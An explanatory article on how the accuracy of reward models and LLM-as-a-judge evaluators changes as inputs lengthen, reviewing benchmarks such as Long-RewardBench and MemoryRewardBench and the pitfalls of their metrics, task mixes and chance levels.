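# Reward model and LLM-judge accuracy as conversation length grows

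## What reward models and judges read, and how their accuracy is measured

A reward model is a program that estimates how good a chatbot's response is. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train reward models on records of which responses people preferred. They then use the reward models in place of people, who are too slow and expensive to rate millions of responses. A prompted judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge", is a general-purpose LLM prompted to evaluate responses without special training for the task. Reward model scores influence which behaviour training reinforces, and judges' evaluations influence how chatbots are ranked.

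Reward models and LLM judges have to read the conversation before they can assess a reply. That used to mean reading a question and an answer. A conversation may now run to dozens of exchanges, with documents and program output in between, and the right reply may depend on something the user mentioned near the start. Whether evaluators make more mistakes as the conversation grows is several questions, because "grows" can mean several things, and the relevant accuracy figures are easy to misread.

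### How a reward model learns to score

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers usually train a reward model. People read a prompt and two completions and choose the better one. The developers then copy a language model, replace the layers that predict the next word with a single linear layer that outputs one number, and train the copy until chosen completions tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also counts rankings by another language model, or by automatic checks against a known answer, as preferences.

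The link between the numbers and the preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. Let h be the history, meaning everything in the conversation before the response under evaluation. Let a and b be two candidate responses, and let r be the reward model's score. The probability that a person prefers a to b is the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

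P(a preferred to b, given h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(h, a) − r(h, b)]))

When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the response people chose. This loss is 0.13 if the model scored that response two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scored it two points lower.

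Only the difference between the two scores matters, so any quantity that depends on the history h alone cancels when added to both. A reward model could therefore give lower scores as the history grows without losing accuracy, provided both candidates follow the same history. The cancellation fails when the histories differ. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to two complete conversations instead of two replies, so any drift in scores with length affects the comparison unless training has removed it.

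Malik and colleagues list the uses of the finished reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot in training writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N candidates and the user gets the one with the highest score, with no change to the parameters. Developers also use the scores to filter data, keeping the top-scoring responses for further training. A misjudgment in best-of-N sampling results in one bad reply, but in RLHF it can do more harm because the optimiser makes the chatbot more likely to repeat whatever scored highly.

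### Scalar or generative, pointwise or pairwise

A scalar reward model outputs one number per response. Other terms for it include "discriminative" (*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, 2025) and "sequence classifier" (Huang, He and colleagues, *Long-form RewardBench*, 2026).

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. Developers train it to produce a judgment in words, usually some reasoning followed by a choice or a score, and a script extracts the verdict from the text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, point out a practical difference. A scalar model generally returns the same number every time it reads the same input, so running it again gains nothing. A generative model can write several different critiques of one response, and one can add up the scores. (There are hybrids that output both a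 critique and a separate number.)

A prompted judge also writes out its verdict, but it has no special training for judging. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic study of the method, with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 as judges.

A pointwise evaluator scores each candidate separately, and the scores are then compared. This is the most widely used pattern, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). A pairwise evaluator reads both candidates together and picks one. Scalar models usually work pointwise, while generative models and prompted judges do either. Liu and colleagues also call an evaluator pointwise if it reads all the responses in one prompt but scores each separately. Because questions about length depend on how much text is in the prompt, it is safer to reserve the term for evaluators that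 read one candidate at a time.

Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise scores may miss subtle differences between two answers. Pairwise comparison, however, takes more judgments, since ten candidates need 45 comparisons but only ten pointwise scores. It is also prone to position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or, less often, second). When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers and then swapped their order, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. These percentages are a poor guide to current judges, because the models date from 2023 and some of the answers were so alike that people could not have separated them either. To deal with the bias, Zheng and colleagues asked twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if both verdicts agreed. Li and colleagues later ran each comparison in both orders too.

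### What gets longer

Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy and later asks for a dinner recipe. One candidate reply includes satay sauce, which is usually made with peanuts, and the other does not. Anyone who has read the whole conversation knows that the reply without satay sauce is better.

There are at least five ways to make this example longer. The history can contain more tokens, the words and word fragments in which language models process text. It can also contain more turns, each consisting of a user message and the assistant's reply. The same 12,000 tokens might be 60 turns of 200 tokens or three turns of 4,000. The user can paste a long document into the prompt, such as a cookbook chapter, which adds thousands of tokens without adding a turn. The recipes themselves can be longer, so that the satay sauce is one line among hundreds. Finally, the distance between the allergy and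 the recipe can increase while the total length stays fixed, if the allergy comes up in the second turn instead of the fiftieth.

What a study can show depends on which of these it varies. Huang and colleagues lengthen the response. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) mainly lengthens the documents and other material that the response should draw on. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), the evaluator reads an agent's trajectory, a record of its messages, its calls to software tools and the tools' replies. None of these studies tests long chats. An evaluator that overlooks a fact deep in a pasted report may well overlook the allergy too. But the facts in a report usually don't change, whereas users correct themselves, drop plans and change instructions, so an evaluator reading a chat must also work out which earlier statements still hold. Results on documents therefore carry over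 to conversations only in part, and measuring how much requires testing conversations.

### Two replies or two conversations

In the allergy example, both candidates follow the same history, and the evaluator chooses between two final responses. In a different task, two chatbots each talk with a user from the first message, and the evaluator decides which whole conversation went better. The decisive mistake may then be in any one turn, or it may involve several turns, as when a chatbot's ninth reply contradicts a promise it made in its fourth.

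Choosing between two responses to the same conversation history can be easier than it looks. If one response is a recipe that breaks off halfway through, an evaluator can reject it without reading the history. A pair tests how well an evaluator reads a long history only if the correct choice depends on something in that history. One useful control is to run the evaluator again with the history deleted. If accuracy hardly changes, the pairs were not measuring how well the evaluator reads the history.

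The amount of text also differs. An example is a 12,000-token history (roughly 9,000 English words) with 400-token replies, excluding the evaluator's own instructions.

| Task | Text in one call | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise score for one final response | history and one reply | 12,400 |
| Pairwise choice between two final responses | history and two replies | 12,800 |
| Pairwise choice between two whole conversations | two histories and two replies | 24,800 |

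The input length doubles only in the last case. When the history is shared, going from pointwise to pairwise adds about 3%, so if a pairwise judge does worse than a pointwise one on such pairs, the extra length is unlikely to be the reason. A pointwise evaluator can also score whole conversations one at a time, at 12,400 tokens each, but it can't compare them directly. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls without changing the length of each call.

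When responses are much longer than the prompt, a pairwise judge reads nearly twice as much text as a pointwise reward model. For a 200-token question and 4,000-token answers, a pointwise call contains 4,200 tokens and a pairwise call contains 8,200. Comparisons between the two on tests that lengthen the response should account for this difference.

Splitting a conversation into separate prompts might reduce how much a judge has to read, but it can also make earlier responses harder to find. Zheng and colleagues gave the judge each turn of two-turn conversations in a separate prompt and found that it could have trouble locating the assistant's earlier response. In one example, GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict because it referred to the wrong text. Showing both conversations in full in a single prompt largely fixed the problem. This adds little reading at two turns, but at sixty turns it requires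 the most reading of any option in the table.

Reward models and judges also have a context window, which is the largest number of tokens they can accept. Li and colleagues trained their reward models on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens and stopped their test conversations after three turns so that everything would fit. A 12,000-token history is nearly six times that training limit.

### Accuracy and chance

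The standard measure is preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the candidate that the benchmark labels as better. To study the effect of length, researchers group the pairs into bins by length and compute the accuracy of each bin. The results are noisy when bins are small. With 150 pairs and a true accuracy near 50%, chance alone can move the result by up to about eight points either way, so a five-point dip between neighbouring bins could easily be due to chance.

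Random guessing scores 50% when the evaluator picks the better of two responses. When it must pick the one good response among N, guessing scores 1/N, or 25% for the sets of four that Malik and colleagues use in most of their benchmark. Ranking all the responses is harder, and a random order is fully correct 16.7% of the time for three responses and 4.2% for four. If the metric is instead the share of responses ranked in the correct position, guessing again averages 1/N. An accuracy of 40% is therefore below chance on pairs but well above chance for picking the one good response among four.

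A judge's score also depends on how the benchmark handles ties and answer order. Zheng and colleagues put random agreement at 33% when ties are allowed. If a benchmark gives credit only when the judge picks the right answer in both orders, a judge that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. Both would score 50% if each pair were shown once in a random order.

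Pointwise scores often tie when a language model grades responses from 1 to 10. If the correct response ties with one other for the top grade, Malik and colleagues award half a point, while Huang and colleagues count the item as wrong. Under Huang and colleagues' rule, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) scored 41.1% when it graded each response separately and 60.9% when it picked the best one from the set. They attribute the gap to identical grades. Scalar models rarely produce ties because their scores are fine-grained.

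Lambert and colleagues note that no model can be expected to score far above 60 to 70% accuracy on several older human preference datasets, because the people who labeled them disagreed with one another. A score of 68% on such data may therefore be close to the highest achievable.

### Why accuracy can fall below chance

An evaluator that does worse than a coin seems to have learned something backwards. Usually there is a duller explanation. Generative reward models and prompted judges have to write their verdict in a form that a script can read, and sometimes they do not: they ramble, ignore the requested format or never reach a decision. With a commercial model, Malik and colleagues add, a safety filter may block the request. Researchers normally count such invalid outputs as wrong, so that

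observed accuracy = valid share × accuracy on valid outputs

If 60% of the outputs are valid and 70% of those are correct, the observed accuracy is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. This is eight points below the 50% expected by chance, even though the evaluator is 20 points above chance when it gives a valid answer. At 70% accuracy on valid outputs, the observed accuracy falls below 50% when more than about 29% of outputs are invalid.

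An evaluator that always answers and is usually wrong could also score 42%. Invalid outputs call for a stricter output format and wrong answers call for a better evaluator, but accuracy alone doesn't show which is the problem. The evaluator might not have scored 70% on the items it failed to answer, since those may have been the hard ones. If every output had been valid, the total could have been anywhere from 42% to 82%. If the researchers had replaced each invalid output with a coin toss, they would have reported about 62%.

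Huang and colleagues gave sets of four long responses to three generative models specially trained as judges. Between 8% and 74% of the outputs were invalid, depending on the model and on whether it had to grade the responses or choose among them. When choosing, Selene-1-Mini (8 billion parameters) scored 57.3% with 7.9% of outputs invalid, and RISE-Judge (32 billion) scored 51.6% with 23.3% invalid. If the scores and invalid shares cover the same items, dividing each score by the share of valid outputs gives about 62% for Selene and 67% for RISE, which reverses their order. Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to training that fitted the models too closely to choosing between two responses. Long input may cause similar failures. Tang and colleagues attribute a set of below-chance results on their long-context benchmark to "severe format misalignment".

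A scalar reward model always outputs a number, so accuracy well below 50% on pairs means that it tends to prefer the worse response. But if the software cuts off whatever exceeds the context window, the model still outputs a score, and you can't tell from the score that part of the conversation was missing.

### Why high benchmark scores leave the question open

Reward models do well on the standard tests. The scalar model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B reached 95.1% on RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in March 2024. On the harder RewardBench 2, the best result in its 2025 paper was 84.1%, from the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

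Those tests consist mostly of short inputs. Huang and colleagues say the texts in existing benchmarks are tens to hundreds of tokens long. Malik and colleagues' sample prompts for RewardBench 2 are about a line each, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. RewardBench's only multi-turn data is one of four sets in a section that counts half as much as each of the others. That set therefore makes up under 3% of the overall score. Later papers often leave that section out. Li and colleagues, for example, study multi-turn conversation and report only the other four sections.

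Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark accuracy predicts how well reward models work in use. Across 113 reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked in best-of-N sampling. The relationship was much weaker for RLHF. Reward models with scores from about 50% to 68% produced chatbots of roughly equal quality, as long as the reward model and chatbot came from the same model family and had seen similar prompts. The best-of-N result is good evidence that preference accuracy reflects a real ability to pick better responses. But the tasks were mathematics problems, factual questions, short programs and single instructions, so the correlation doesn't show whether a reward model can find a peanut allergy mentioned 12,000 tokens earlier.

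## Benchmarks that sort preference pairs by context length

In October 2025, Tang and colleagues introduced Long-RewardBench alongside their LongRM reward models. The benchmark has 1,900 items across seven tasks, which can be sorted by input length, from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The long part of the input is usually a document, a body of code or a list of worked examples.

### How Long-RewardBench produces good and bad responses

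Tang and colleagues used existing long-context test sets, in which each item has a question, a context and a reference answer. They had several language models answer each question and scored every answer with an automatic metric. For summaries they used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference summary's wording appears in the answer in the same order. They treated the higher-scoring response as the correct choice. People didn't compare the responses, so a good summary in unusual wording could be labeled worse.

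Of the 1,900 items, 1,000 are pairs. Half of the pairs compare two different models. In the other half, one model wrote both responses, one of them from a damaged input. Tang and colleagues damaged inputs by adding 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of distracting text or cutting 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of context. They also removed the documents that held the answer for question answering, cut part of the source for summaries, and inserted false references for citation tasks. The preferred response typically scored 40% to 80% higher than the other. In the remaining 900 items, the evaluator ranks two, three or four responses.

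This method makes long pairs easier to produce, since nobody has to read 128,000 tokens to label them. But an evaluator may be able to judge some pairs without reading the context either. For example, a model that never received the key document may reply that the text doesn't mention the subject, and a judge can mark that reply down without seeing the text. Tang and colleagues don't report a control run with the context deleted, so the number of such pairs is unknown.

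### The fall below 50% at 4,000 tokens

The paper's best-known result comes from a preliminary study of four evaluators from 2024 and 2025. Tang and colleagues tested two general-purpose models (Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B) and two generative reward models (Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B and Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B), using 150 pairs for each of seven length intervals. The pairs came from two tasks, answering questions about a single document and solving synthetic reasoning problems with the relevant facts scattered through filler text.

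Below 1,000 tokens, most of the four evaluators did well, and Skywork-Critic was right almost every time on the document questions. At 4K tokens, all four scored below 50%. None stayed consistently above 50% between 4K and 128K, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning problems at 128K. Tang and colleagues concluded that even strong 70-billion-parameter evaluators become nearly random once the context exceeds 4K.

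The margin of about eight points for 150 pairs is far too small to explain a fall from almost 100%, but it is large enough that the ups and downs between 4K and 128K could be noise. Seven intervals of 150 pairs make 1,050 per task, but the finished benchmark has only 363 single-document questions and 154 synthetic problems, so the study must have used other items or repeated some. If it repeated many, the true margin is wider than eight points.

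### Scores that rise with length

The paper's main results don't match this headline. The table gives preference accuracy in percent on the pairs, where guessing scores 50%.

| Length | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Skywork-Critic-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Hermes-3-70B | Con-J-Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 61.4 | 57.9 | 59.5 | 74.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 44.0 |
| 8K | 57.1 | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 55.0 | 13.6 |
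| 16K | 59.6 | 57.5 | 60.5 | 44.5 | 30.1 | 27.4 | 0 |
| 32K | 64.2 | 56.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 20.4 | 16.8 | 0 |
| 64K | 69.8 | 64.7 | 59.0 | 45.7 | 15.5 | 19.0 | 0 |
| 128K | 80.8 | 80.9 | 42.6 | 36.5 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

Llama-3.3-70B was below 50% at 4K in the preliminary study but scores 74.9% here, probably because the tasks differ. Single-document questions and synthetic problems make up only 52 of the benchmark's 445 items at 4K, so the headline result is based on a small and apparently difficult part of it. Skywork-Critic-8B stays roughly level up to 64K. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro do best on the longest inputs.

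Gemma-2-27B scores zero on the longer inputs because they exceed its 8K context window. Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B has the same window and also scores zero from 16K up. Con-J-Qwen2-7B has a 32K window and gets almost nothing right at 128K.

Hermes-3-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have 128K windows, so their low scores well below that length must have another cause. Scores of 10% or 20% on pairs almost certainly mean the model often failed to produce a usable verdict. If Hermes had remained right in 61.4% of the verdicts it gave, its 9.6% at 128K would mean it gave a usable verdict on only about one pair in six. Tang and colleagues don't report the share of usable verdicts, so we can't tell from the table how much judging ability these models lost, if any.

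### Different pairs at different lengths

Long-RewardBench doesn't take one set of pairs and lengthen it. Each bin contains different items, and the tasks change along with the length.

| Task | 4K | 16K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 52 (12%) | 53 (18%) | 122 (46%) |
| Summaries | 162 (36%) | 54 (18%) | 52 (20%) |
| Safety | 107 (24%) | 21 (7%) | 0 |
| Citations | 30 (7%) | 130 (44%) | 0 |
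| Code | 25 (6%) | 7 (2%) | 62 (23%) |
| Learning from examples | 46 (10%) | 22 (7%) | 19 (7%) |
| Mathematics | 23 (5%) | 9 (3%) | 10 (4%) |
| All items | 445 | 296 | 265 |

Single-document questions make up 17 of the 445 items at 4K and 119 of the 265 at 128K. A judge that is weak at these questions would seem to get worse with length even if length had no effect on it.

These counts include the ranking items, whereas the accuracy table covers only pairs. The mix of pairs is probably no more even, because Tang and colleagues appear to have sorted all the pairs by length without rebalancing them. Most of the scores in the accuracy table are exact fractions of 295 items at 4K, 191 at 8K, 146 at 16K, 137 at 32K, 116 at 64K and 115 at 128K. Those numbers add up to 1,000, the number of pairs in the whole benchmark.

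The safety items show how much this can matter. All 140 are pairs, and 107 of them are in the 4K bin, where they make up more than a third of the pairs. None are above 16K. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on only 37.9% of the safety pairs. If that rate also holds at 4K, it was right on about 69% of the other 4K pairs, and excluding the safety pairs removes half of its apparent improvement between 4K and 128K. Qwen2.5-72B was right on 73.8% of the safety pairs, so excluding them under the same assumption lowers its 4K score to about 54% and makes its improvement larger.

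The kind of comparison also changes with context length. Tang and colleagues say that the 500 pairs with both responses from one model have contexts of 16K to 128K, and the bin sizes above show only 514 pairs in that range. So nearly all the pairs at 4K and 8K compare two different models, while nearly all the longer ones compare a model's normal answer with its answer to a damaged input. The sharp drop that Con-J and Llama-3.3-70B show between 8K and 16K coincides with this change.

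Tang and colleagues retrained four small models to judge long inputs, and all four were more accurate at 128K (73.9–87.0%) than at 4K (60.3–65.4%). The 128K pairs therefore seem to be easier for a model that can read the whole input and answer in the right format. This makes the rise of Gemini and Qwen2.5 less impressive, and the failures of the other models at 128K more serious.

### A ranking metric that does not fit its chance levels

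For the 900 ranking items, Tang and colleagues define the score as the share of positions at which the evaluator's ranking agrees with the correct one:

score = (1/N) × (number of positions i where the predicted response equals the correct response)

Random guessing on this metric averages 1/N for N responses, which is 50% for two, 33.3% for three and 25% for four. With three responses, one of the six possible orders gets all three positions right, three get exactly one right, and two get none right. That makes 6 correct positions out of 18.

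The paper instead gives chance levels of 50%, 16.7% and 4.2%, which fit a metric that requires the whole order to be correct (1/N!). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.6% on sets of four, which is twice the stated chance level but about a third of the level that fits the formula. A scalar reward model, GRM-Llama3-8B, scored 33.6% on sets of three and 24.7% on sets of four, almost exactly the chance levels that fit the formula.

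The same problem affects the paper's overall averages. Under the formula, the chance level for the whole benchmark, weighted by the number of items, is 43.4%, not the stated 37.5%. Gemini's overall score of 40.9% lies between the two, so whether it beat chance depends on which metric Tang and colleagues actually computed. The accuracy figures by length are unaffected because they come only from pairs.

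### How the judgments go wrong

Tang and colleagues also read the evaluators' written output. On long inputs, the evaluators often ignored the required format or gave verdicts with no basis in the context. Some explanations contradicted the verdict, for example by arguing for one response when the judge picked the other. These contradictions count as wrong answers, even though the reasoning may have been sound. Tang and colleagues take these failures as a sign that the models can still evaluate but fail to follow the context and their instructions. They don't report how common each failure is.

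They then examined attention, the weights a language model gives to earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In a synthetic task with known supporting facts and distractions, they measured what share of a fact's tokens were among the most heavily weighted. They also combined each weight with the gradient of the model's prediction loss to estimate how much each token influenced the output. Some tokens with a strong influence received little attention, while irrelevant text received a lot. This fits with verdicts that ignore the context, but the analysis doesn't show that misplaced attention caused the wrong verdicts, or that it grows steadily with length.

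Further training can undo much of the loss. Con-J-Qwen2-7B's score at 128K rose from 0.8% to 73.9% after fine-tuning on long examples and then on judgments with consistent explanations. Much of that gain must come from producing usable verdicts, since the model produced almost none before. The retrained model still scored only 48.2% at 32K. Its score on the short RewardBench barely changed (84.4% to 84.3%).

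### Judges from 2026 on the same pairs

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, ran newer judges on 243 of the Long-RewardBench pairs in November 2026. He took up to 60 pairs per length bin from 4K to 64K and spread them across the tasks. This reduces the effect of the task mix changing with length, but some lengths still have no safety pairs. Besides prompted judges, he tested decision models, which read a text and a multiple-choice question and return a probability for each option. Because they generate no text, they can't produce rambling answers or break a format, so their errors are misjudgments unless the input is too long or the call fails.

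The next table covers the 216 pairs that fit within Kev-4B's 64K input limit. Kev-4B is a small decision model with 4 billion parameters, and Jev 1.14 is a stronger commercial one.

| Evaluator | 4K (59 pairs) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
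| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 77.8 |
| Kev-4B | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 |

GPT-5.6 shows no steady decline, and at 4K it scores well above every evaluator in the 2025 table. Because the bins are small, the comparisons here pool the pairs from 8K to 32K. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 scores 79.7% on those pairs, against 83.1% at 4K. Opus 5.5 scores 69.6% against 79.7%, a gap that could still be chance. Kev-4B scores 57.4% against 78.0%, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance. Kev-4B's drop is better evidence that judgment itself gets worse than anything in the 2025 table, because the model returned a valid answer for every one of these pairs. Most of the drop also happens between 4K and 8K, before the kind of comparison changes.

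Context windows still distort some of the totals. The decision model d1-ultra, which has a 32K window, scored 73.8% on the pairs it answered but 45.9% on all 243, because Subramanian counted rejected inputs as wrong.

The labels may limit how high any judge can score. Opus 5.5 reached 94.7% on JudgeBench, a set of shorter pairs with objectively correct answers, but only 71.8% on the Long-RewardBench pairs. Some of that gap may come from the judge disagreeing with ROUGE-L and similar metrics. The results stop at 64K, where there are too few pairs to support firm conclusions.

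### Sorting by length within each task

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) avoided the changing mix of tasks by comparing accuracy only within each dataset. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has long responses, averaging about 9,250 tokens, and labels from experts. It combines six datasets, including research reports, scientific surveys, fiction and medical reviews. They divided each dataset into four equal groups from shortest to longest. The judges were Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6.

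Accuracy generally fell with length in one of the two sets of research reports, the scientific surveys, and a set of worked solutions whose final answer the judge had to check. In the other set of reports, accuracy peaked in the second-shortest group. Accuracy showed no general decline on the fiction or the medical reviews, and some judges did better on the longer stories. Chen and colleagues conclude that "longer is worse" is not a general rule.

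The flat results are weaker evidence than they look, because "long" means something different in each dataset. The median story is about 2,200 tokens, and the median survey is about 36,000. A judge that does equally well on short and long stories has hardly been tested on long inputs. The surveys are a much harder test, since each topic has about four and a judge ranking all of them reads roughly 115,000 tokens. The four judges still matched the experts on 65% to 71% of the structure comparisons.

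Chen and colleagues also count an input as wrong if it overflows the context window. Overflows occurred mainly when they added reference answers and grading criteria to the prompt, and they left these additions out of the length analysis.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that judges were less accurate on three benchmarks when the prompt exceeded their context window and had to be truncated. The drop was often large for models with short windows. These models also mostly did worse than the best model on each benchmark when the prompt fit, so truncation doesn't fully explain their lower accuracy.

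On some benchmarks, judges do poorly with long or supplied contexts. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *LRBench and Judge-R1* that leading judges struggle to spot subtle reasoning errors in long medical, legal and academic-review material. In *Does Context Matter?* (2025), the best of 18 models, OpenAI's o1, reached about 55% consistent accuracy when checking responses against a given context. These results show that the tasks are difficult, but showing that length makes them difficult would also require the judges' scores on short versions.

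### Notes on long texts and long conversations

*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to long chats. Some systems read a long text in pieces and keep notes because they can't hold all of it at once. The judge receives the original text, two sets of notes and the answers they led to, and must pick the better set. The 2,400 pairs range from 8K to 128K tokens and are divided equally among reasoning over documents, conversations of up to hundreds of turns, and long-form writing. The researchers made the worse set by adding redundant notes, removing key information, skipping updates or altering the writing instructions. All 13 judges accept at least 128K tokens, and unreadable verdicts count as wrong.

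All twelve judges in the length table except Qwen2.5-7B were less accurate at 128K than at 8K. The eight newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, lost between two and eight points. Llama-3.3-70B lost almost 30. Qwen2.5-72B lost nearly ten, although it had gained 19 between 4K and 128K on Long-RewardBench. That gain was probably due to the preference pairs in Long-RewardBench.

The task mix is more even here, but it still varies within each third of the benchmark. The second row of the table estimates the effect of this variation from the accuracy the paper reports for each of its ten settings. It shows the score Opus 4.5 would have had if only the mix changed and length made no difference within any setting.

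| Evaluator | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9 | 79.7 | 78.3 | 73.4 | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, from the mix alone | 70.4 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.1 | 58.1 | 53.2 | 46.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 44.6 | 35.8 |

Most of the jump from 8K to 16K comes from the mix. After that correction, Opus 4.5 is about two points above expectation at 16K and 32K, slightly below it at 64K, and five points below it at 128K. The raw scores suggest a loss of two points between 8K and 128K, and the corrected ones suggest nearly six. The mix can't account for Llama-3.3-70B's collapse. (The paper gives two different overall scores for that model, 57.6% and 52.9%, so its figures are less certain.)

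The conversation pairs resemble the peanut allergy example. A faulty set of notes might omit the turn where the user mentions the allergy, and the judge can catch this only by checking the notes against the conversation. Opus 4.5 averaged 68.3% on these pairs and 87.1% on the writing pairs. When Tang and colleagues added short topic labels to the notes, GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy on conversations rose from 62.0% to 75.9%, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding the relevant passage. They report accuracy by length only for the three tasks combined, so the six-point loss covers all three, not just conversations.

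## Controlled tests that plant one error in longer and longer text

When researchers sort existing test items by length, as in Long-RewardBench, the tasks and kinds of error often change with length. Planting an error avoids most of these changes. The researcher inserts a mistake at a known place in a sound text and checks whether the evaluator can tell the damaged copy from the original, then repeats the test with the same kind of mistake in a longer text or at a different place. Nobody has to judge which version is better, because the researcher knows which one contains the planted mistake.

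### Comparing each error with its clean original

Counting how many planted errors an evaluator catches can be misleading if it also flags error-free text. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in the records of a simulated customer-support agent. In one type of fault, the agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, but its final reply stayed the same word for word. The judge, Qwen2.5-14B, received only the customer's request and the reply, so it could not detect such a fault. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type, and it flagged the fault-free originals just as often. A smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B, received every step and flagged 99% of all the faults, but it also flagged all 100 clean records.

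Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

paired discrimination = share of faulty versions flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

The subtraction matters when length varies, because a judge may flag long texts more often whether or not they contain an error. Suppose a judge flags 60% of faulty short texts and 20% of clean ones, but 80% of faulty long texts and 60% of clean ones. It catches more errors in the long texts, yet its paired discrimination falls from 40 points to 20. Preference pairs control for this because the evaluator has to choose between the damaged version and the original, so a tendency to flag both equally doesn't help it.

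These tests also need to control the position and size of the error. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a test of judges that read mathematical solutions. The researchers changed one number between 40% and 70% of the way through each solution, so that a judge couldn't find the error by checking only the first or last step. Every wrong number resembled the correct one, for example with two digits swapped.

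### The needle test in Long-form RewardBench

Huang and colleagues applied this approach to a reward model and a prompted judge. They call it a needle-in-a-haystack test, after tests in which a language model must find one planted fact in a long text. Here the needle is an error and the haystack is a chatbot's response. They built the pairs as follows:

1. They picked 100 instructions at random from their benchmark, leaving out the reasoning problems because an inserted error would disrupt the logic.
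2. Gemini 2.5 wrote eight responses to each instruction, ranging from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.
3. For the worse version of a response, they inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase.
4. For the better version, they inserted a similar statement at the same place that was true or harmless.

Without the last step, an evaluator could identify the worse version just by noticing a sentence that interrupted the flow. GPT-4o wrote the false statements to fit the surrounding text, while the harmful phrases came from a predefined set.

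The paper is unclear about how many errors a long response contains. Huang and colleagues give the number of insertions as the length divided by 1,000, which suggests one error in a 1,000-token response and eight in an 8,000-token response. Long items should then be easier, since noticing any one of the eight is enough, and the test would understate the harm done by length. But the total of 7,200 pairs suggests that each pair has only one error. If every response contained all its errors at once, there would be 100 × 8 × 2 = 1,600 pairs. Making a separate pair for each insertion gives

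100 instructions × (1 + 2 + … + 8) insertions × 2 types of error = 7,200 pairs

Huang and colleagues also sort the results by the position of the error, which would be hard if a pair had eight errors. So longer responses probably gave them more pairs to test, rather than easier pairs. If so, each combination of length, position and error type has about 100 pairs, and chance alone could move its accuracy by up to ten points either way. The broad trends are based on many more pairs.

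The prompted judge was GPT-4o (the August 2024 version). Its accuracy was relatively high on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally fell as responses got longer. It was less accurate when the error was in the middle of the response than when it was near the beginning or end. Language models that answer questions about long texts often show the same pattern, known as "lost in the middle".

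Length had much less effect on the reward model, a scalar model called Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, but it was better at detecting errors near the end of the text. Huang and colleagues suggest that this comes from training, where the two texts in a pair start with the same prompt and differ only afterwards, so the model may have learned to give more weight to the later part.

This comparison included only one scalar model and one generative model, both from 2024, so it doesn't show that scalar models in general handle length better. The two models may also have read different amounts of text at once. The scalar model scored one response at a time. If GPT-4o chose between the two responses, as the generative models did in the benchmark's main results, it had to read about 16,000 tokens to compare two 8,000-token responses.

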